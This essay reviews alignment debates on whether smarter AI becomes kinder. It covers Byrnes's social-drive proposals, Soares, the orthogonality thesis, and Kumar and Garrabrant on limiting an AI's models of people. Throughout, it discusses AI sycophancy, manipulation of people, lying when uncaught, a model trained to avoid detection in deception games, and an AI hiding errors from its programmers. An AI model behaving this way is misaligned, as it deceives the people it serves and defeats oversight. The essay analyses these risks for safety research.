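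Sohl-Dickstein still defends extrapolation. He points out that scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as the model gets larger, often hold from toy systems up to capable models, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. This is a good argument for extending a trend that researchers have measured consistently across a huge range of sizes, but it is weaker here because the trend with size changes direction depending on the difficulty of the questions and the family of models, so it isn't clear which trend to extend.

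Designers can also directly change error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 80 percent of a model's error, averaging eight answers cuts the variance from 0.8 to 0.1 and leaves the bias at 0.2, so incoherence falls from 80 to 33 percent. Averaging works for exam questions but not for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

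### Do people expect smarter machines to be more moral?

People also make inferences from familiar minds to new ones without any data. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mostly in Britain. In one, participants read about either an AI or a man with very low intelligence. The AI then became far more intelligent through a breakthrough in machine learning, and the man through a pill. Participants rated both as more moral afterward, although the story described no change in their values. On a seven-point scale, the rise was about 0.9 points larger for the AI than for the man.

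Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing why people consider an action wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. They did so because participants might have meant only that an intelligent machine would understand morality better, which would be reasonable, since predicting what will hurt someone takes intelligence. Participants expected a more intelligent AI to improve in both, by 1.25 standard deviations for competence and 0.92 for motivation, even though they were told that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also expected it to become more trustworthy, but more dangerous.

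The inference about motivation conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so it is compatible with a correlation among the systems that companies build. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with people's moral judgments, but they attribute this mostly to companies training models to behave well, not to intelligence itself.

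Some participants may have assumed that developers would make a smarter AI behave well, which would be a sensible reason for their answers. Myers and Everett think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the story described a breakthrough only in intelligence and participants made a similar inference about Tom. If people rely on intelligence itself, they may be roughly right about today's models for the wrong reason. If a company released an equally capable model without the safety training, people would probably trust it just as much.

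## What do alignment researchers conclude, and how well do their arguments hold?

Alignment researchers disagree about how social an advanced AI should be and how social it will become if nobody plans for it. The table shows four of their conclusions. Each depends on a correlation among existing minds, a claim about how minds work, or both.

| Conclusion | What people infer from existing minds | What they assume about how minds work |
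|---|---|---|
| Developers should build an AI that cares more about truth than about approval | Blunt, curious people often say true things that others avoid saying | Rewarding a mind for approval teaches it to please |
| An AI that understands people deeply will also care about them | Nearly everyone who understands other people also has some empathy | Understanding feelings may depend on sharing them |
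| An AI won't be kind unless someone makes it kind | Very little | Human kindness depends on details of human evolution and human brains |
| Developers should build an AI that reasons well but knows little about people | Very little | An AI can't tailor a bad answer to its judges if it can't predict what they like |

The inferences in the middle column must meet the conditions for predicting a new mind from familiar ones. The assumptions in the right column could be true of a machine unlike any existing mind, but someone has to show that the assumed mechanism exists.

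### An AI that would rather be right than liked

Steven Byrnes's "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" is a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that researchers have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and plans much as a human brain does. Its programmers have to write a reward function, the part of the program that defines which outcomes are good. Byrnes believes that the brain has one too, which makes food pleasant and injury painful. He wants to learn which parts make people kind and honest, so that programmers can adapt them.

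Byrnes thinks two parts matter most. Sympathy reward, the subject of his *Social drives 1* (2025), makes people feel good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers. Approval reward makes them feel good when a friend thinks well of them. Suppose Ana helps a neighbor carry a sofa upstairs. Sympathy reward makes her glad that he won't hurt his back, and approval reward makes her glad that he is grateful to her. Byrnes argues that approval reward also works when nobody is watching, because people imagine what those they admire would think, and that over time this becomes pride in being a certain kind of person.

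Byrnes thinks an AGI with only sympathy reward would be dangerous because it might maximize pleasure by keeping everyone on heroin. Approval reward would push against this, since people take pride in respecting what others want, but it could also make the AGI eager to impress.

Byrnes's account of the brain is speculative. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), he acknowledges that science has not yet identified the groups of neurons he proposes for telling friends from enemies. One commenter objects that approval can explain why people follow norms, but not why anyone first punished those who broke them, since punishing a liar earns approval only after people have learned to see it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replies that people first got angry for ordinary reasons, such as a sister wanting sushi when they wanted pizza, and that others then learned that anger at something is a sign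 of opposing it. This is plausible, but he worked it out in answer to the objection and has no direct evidence for it.

An experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College gives some support to the general idea that rewards shape whom people care about. Participants came to care more about someone when that person's happiness was linked to their own rewards, and they still cared after the rewards stopped. But the effect was subtle, and the participants learned to care by association, whereas Byrnes's sympathy reward is innate.

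### Two routes to pride in honesty

Byrnes uses the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur, to explain two ways pride can develop. On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up and enjoys their approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine, so he comes to admire people who know a lot about it and is proud to resemble them.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for making an AGI honest. On the person-first route, programmers would pick someone, whom he calls Hugh, and make the AGI want Hugh's approval. Hugh values honesty, but he can approve only of what looks honest to him. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how the AGI comes across. Byrnes expects such an AGI to lie whenever lying impresses Hugh. On the desire-first route, the AGI would hate being confused and enjoy understanding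 things. It would then admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes believes this is how he became scrupulous about honesty himself.

Byrnes expects an ordinary helpful assistant to become sycophantic. If it wants people's approval now, it will flatter them, and if it wants their approval eventually, brainwashing them would work even better. He thinks an assistant that took pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, would still flatter, because most people don't consider it kind to keep pressing a friend who is wrong.

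The evidence on current models supports Byrnes's point about approval. Human raters often prefer agreeable answers, and models trained to be warm made more mistakes. But these are side effects of particular training methods, which developers can change. Byrnes may also be too pessimistic about ordinary helpfulness. Most people would consider it helpful for a doctor to keep urging a reluctant patient to have a lump examined. An assistant that modeled itself on such doctors could be persistent without being a disagreeable nerd.

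"Disagreeable" is also too broad a word for the AGI Byrnes describes. He wants it to care about people but not be deterred by their annoyance, so it would keep the compassion in agreeableness and lose some of the politeness.

A bigger weakness is that someone can dislike confusion without caring about truth. A conspiracy theory can relieve confusion as well as a correct explanation can, and often faster. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, was curious about fairies and eager to share what he thought he had discovered. Byrnes acknowledges that disagreeable nerds disagree with each other, so many of them must be wrong. He hopes researchers can give an AGI more ability and more of the right temperament than any person has. More ability may not be enough, since intelligent people are nearly as prone as others to favor their own side of an argument.

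Byrnes also supports his plan with his impression that a disproportionate number of the people doing good work on AI safety have this temperament. But for years most of their colleagues dismissed the subject, so people who minded disapproval had a reason to stay away. The field could therefore have many disagreeable people even if being disagreeable made nobody more accurate. To know whether the temperament helps, we would also have to count the disagreeable people who joined other unpopular causes and were wrong.

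### What do truth-seekers really want?

One commenter on Byrnes's proposal argues that it depends on what motivates such people. A curious person could study countless questions, and people may choose among them by subconsciously calculating which will bring them status. An AGI without this motive might study trivia unless it had some other long-term goal.

Byrnes replies that the AGI should have long-term goals, such as a good future for life, as long as it has other motives too. He also doubts that status drives truth-seekers. He argues that status is too abstract for genes to build into the brain as a goal, and that people sometimes defend a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. He himself hardly minds annoying someone in public if he is confident he is right.

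This reply separates pride from popularity, but pride may not be a reliable guide either. In the comments on Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), one reader describes replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they chose, and then starting to feel proud of doing things for selfish benefit. This is only one person's account, but an AGI that could edit its own program might make such a change much more easily.

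Another commenter suggests making an AI very risk-averse, so that it would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes answers that such an AI might also prefer to flatter people. Suppose it earns $500 whenever people accept its advice. Telling them what they want to hear earns the money for certain, while honest advice earns it only if they believe something unwelcome. The commenter replies that a risk-averse AI would also care about lowering the chance of a catastrophe. Whether it would then be honest depends on how much it values lowering that chance compared with the payment, so risk aversion alone doesn't prevent sycophancy.

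Byrnes says that he hates his plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

### Does understanding people bring empathy with it?

Byrnes expects a powerful AI that learns by reinforcement to treat people as tools unless programmers deliberately give it something like approval reward. A reader of his *6 reasons* post objects that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are deeply social. The reader argues that an AI would have to understand how people think and feel to deceive and outmaneuver whole societies, and that in humans this understanding is bound up with empathy and moral awareness. The reader accepts that an AI might have the understanding without the empathy and moral awareness, but thinks the burden of proof is on Byrnes.

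This argument is weaker than it seems, because the eight billion people it relies on all inherited the same basic brain design from the same ancestors. For this purpose they are closer to one example than to eight billion, and they can't show whether understanding and empathy would go together in a mind of a different design.

Understanding others and feeling compassion for them don't always go together in people either. Byrnes points out that about 1 percent of people are sociopaths, and that everyone else can understand an enemy without feeling compassion. People lock prison doors because they know prisoners want to escape, and torturers rely on their victims' ability to feel. He concludes that compassion is more like a separate addition to human intelligence than something deeply entwined with it.

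Research on psychopathic and manipulative people only partly supports him. It suggests that understanding and caring are linked in people, but not tightly.

Byrnes's example of enemies is also weak evidence that a mind could learn to understand people without ever having empathy. A torturer may have learned what pain is like for others through ordinary childhood empathy, and lost that empathy for some people later. Lifelong sociopaths are a better test, and many of them do seem to understand people well enough to manipulate them.

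The reader's argument works better for language models, because they learn from human writing, in which understanding and kindness often appear together. Byrnes agrees that today's language models behave to some extent as if they had approval reward. But further training can lead a model to use social skill for other purposes. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on murder-mystery games, it became better at avoiding being caught as the murderer in the more complex games.

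### Would a selfish AI learn to be kind?

Another reader suggests that any intelligent agent might develop something like approval reward because the world is unpredictable. Someone who tips a waiter in a restaurant they will never visit again might be mugged later that day and rescued by the same waiter. Since nobody can foresee such events, behaving well is a sensible rule even for a selfish agent.

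Byrnes replies that intelligent agents learn when to break their rules. He used to wear boots whenever it snowed, but now that he understands why boots help, he sometimes goes without them. A selfish AI could likewise learn why kindness usually benefits it, and stop being kind when it doesn't. If a rescue is worth $1 million to the diner, a $5 tip pays for itself only if it raises the chance of rescue by more than 1 in 200,000. A clever and selfish diner would probably conclude that the tip isn't worth it.

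Experiments on people fit this reply. In Proto and colleagues' repeated games, even most of the high-scoring groups cooperated little once another round became less likely. Cooperation that depends on self-interest can disappear when circumstances change, and an AI much more powerful than people might have little to gain from their goodwill.

### Are smarter people kinder?

People on both sides sometimes argue from what intelligent humans are like. In a discussion of Byrnes's views, one commenter says smarter people have only a "vague and arguable" tendency to be nicer. The commenter suspects that colleagues think otherwise because they mostly meet effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of helping others. A movement that attracts people who are both clever and altruistic will make the two traits seem more closely related than they are. The commenter expects most people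 outside the movement to believe that smarter people are more ruthless.

Another commenter tried to settle the question with an AI model that predicts how answers to survey questions correlate. The model predicted no meaningful correlation between scores on the ACT, an American college admissions test, and agreement with statements about doing good. This is only a prediction, but measurements of agreeableness and compassion don't show a clear tendency either, so "vague and arguable" is a fair summary.

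Even a clear correlation between intelligence and kindness in people would be weak evidence about AI. Intelligent people might be kinder because they tend to have safer jobs and more money, which makes it easier to be generous, or more ruthless because schools taught them to compete. Neither cause would apply to an AI, which doesn't earn money or go to school.

### Is human kindness an accident of human brains?

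Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that kindness won't arise in an AI just because its training rewards cooperation. In his view, people are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them as allies. But an AI could earn trust without caring about anyone, for example by keeping a reputation for honesty or letting others inspect its plans.

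Soares thinks it plausible that human empathy also depends on a shortcut, in which people understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. Imagining someone else's burned hand then produces something like one's own pain. An AI that predicts people with separate machinery could know exactly how much a burn hurts without being troubled by it. Soares offers this as only one of many ways a different design could lead to different motives.

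He adds that any kindness an AI learned might not survive once the AI started to examine its own goals. For example, an AI might care only about people who are smiling in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might stop caring about them, whereas a person who noticed a similar inconsistency might start caring about distant strangers too.

Soares compares the belief that all minds resemble human ones to a mistake that someone who knew only horses might make, which is to expect every powerful vehicle to taste good when cooked. This seems less likely the more one learns about how machines work.

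Soares's argument is about mechanisms, so a correlation between intelligence and kindness in people wouldn't refute it. But it depends on a guess about how empathy works and assumes that developers won't deliberately build empathy into an AI. One commenter agrees that kindness won't appear by default, but points out that developers don't have to repeat human evolution. They could study how the brain produces empathy and design an AI to do something similar, including modeling others as it models itself if empathy requires that. The commenter also thinks that an AI that already valued kindness would try not to change its goals in ways that removed that value. Soares's argument is therefore a better reason to expect that kindness will take deliberate work than to think kindness is impossible.

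*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI's motives have to resemble ours. Image-recognition systems classify pictures in a somewhat inhuman way and can be fooled by altered images that wouldn't fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough for many purposes. Similarly, an AI with a messy set of strange motives might behave safely enough.

The comparison is reassuring mainly for ordinary tasks. An image that fools such a system rarely turns up by chance, but an attacker can find one by searching. A powerful AI that searches millions of plans for the one that best satisfies its strange motives could likewise find one that is terrible for people, even if most of the plans are harmless.

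### Why intelligence alone doesn't determine goals

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, underlies this dispute. It is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The claim allows for exceptions. A mind too simple to understand what a forest is can't have the goal of protecting forests, and a mind whose goal is to become stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

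Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) compares an AI with an intelligent alien. The alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring because it evolved, but an AI doesn't have to care about any of them.

The thesis is about which goals an intelligent AI could have, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that such an AI will be cruel. An AI's goals depend on how developers build and train it. But the thesis does rule out the argument that an AI must be kind because it is intelligent. One brilliant but heartless person is evidence for the thesis, even if most brilliant people are kind.

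Anyone who expects an AI to be ruthless therefore needs a further argument. Byrnes gives one in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An AI can't found a company or create a new science by acting at random, so it needs a way to find actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two are practical. It can imitate people, which also gives it much of their decency but can't take it far beyond what they know. Or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which could take it much further. In an AI that searches this way, a harmless-looking rule such as "it's bad to lie" tends to become "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

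This argument is about mechanisms, so the existence of kind people and polite chatbots doesn't refute it. But the division into imitators and searchers may be too neat because, as one commenter points out, developers increasingly combine imitation with reinforcement learning. A model trained both ways might first learn human-like goals from human writing and then become better at achieving them. Byrnes replies that if models worked on their own for the equivalent of centuries, what they had learned from people would gradually lose its influence.

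If Byrnes is right, we might expect models to become more ruthless as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in their training. The evidence from economic games is mixed. The newer models that cooperated whenever it was clearly in their own interest aren't evidence against his view, because a ruthless player would do the same. A better test would be whether models keep their promises when they would gain by breaking them and nobody could find out.

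### An AI that knows little about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant propose avoiding some of these dangers by building AI that reasons well but models people as little as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they imagine asking an AI to design a city's transit system and getting a design that looks good to the people who check it. If the AI has learned a lot about what people approve of, that may be the only reason the design looks good.

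Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 20 percent of an AI's designs are good, and the checkers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the AI knows little about people, the checkers might mistakenly approve 10 percent of its bad designs. The chance that an approved design is good is then

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If the AI understands the checkers well enough to get 60 percent of its bad designs past them, the chance falls to

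(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

The checkers are equally careful in both cases, but their approval means much less in the second. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, which makes the exam score a weaker measure of what the student knows.

They also think programming errors would be less dangerous in an AI that is ignorant of people. If a mistake made an AI pursue the opposite of its goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them. An AI that understands people would also be better at hiding such a mistake from its programmers.

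Kumar and Garrabrant would give up social skill because it makes an AI harder to check. Their proposal doesn't assume that social skill leaves less capacity for logic, and there is little evidence that it does.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that an AI that doesn't model people might not be very useful. A transit planner has to know when people travel and how far they will walk, and it is hard to tell such an AI what people want. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. A critic of the proposal adds that an AI probably needs some information about people before people can sensibly audit its work, and thinks independent audits matter far less than getting the AI's design right.

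### Could it learn about people anyway?

Byrnes doubts that an AI would stay ignorant of people. An AI that could learn to repair a device nobody has invented yet could also learn to manipulate people, and would have reason to, since manipulation is useful for almost any goal. If programmers switched off the part of the AI that predicts people, the general part could build a replacement. He compares this to the way some autistic people learn to understand others deliberately, without relying on social instincts. Another commenter describes this as doing "in software" what most people do "in hardware".

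Baron-Cohen's suggestion that some people learn to predict others by forming rules about their behavior fits this comparison. So does evidence that language models' social reasoning draws partly on general skills, such as keeping track of objects, which an AI would need for other work.

But an autistic person who learns social rules grows up among people, can ask a friend what a remark meant, and has human feelings to draw on. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI only in a computer-generated world without people, as one way to keep it from modeling them. Such an AI would have none of these sources to learn from, and even a brilliant reasoner can't work out much about a species it has no information on. But it would be hard to keep the AI from learning about people once they start giving it real problems to solve.

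The comparison is also only about reading people. Autistic people do have social motives, and Byrnes suspects that autism often involves unusually strong social reactions. He notes that many autistic people find eye contact unpleasant, whereas someone with no social drives would be indifferent to it.

Byrnes thinks changing what an AI wants is more promising than limiting what it knows. Programmers could build a detector that recognizes when an AI is thinking about manipulating someone and makes that thought unpleasant, so the AI turns to something else. The AI could then understand people without wanting to exploit them. Byrnes thinks such a detector could work most of the time, but he knows of no way to guarantee that it always would.
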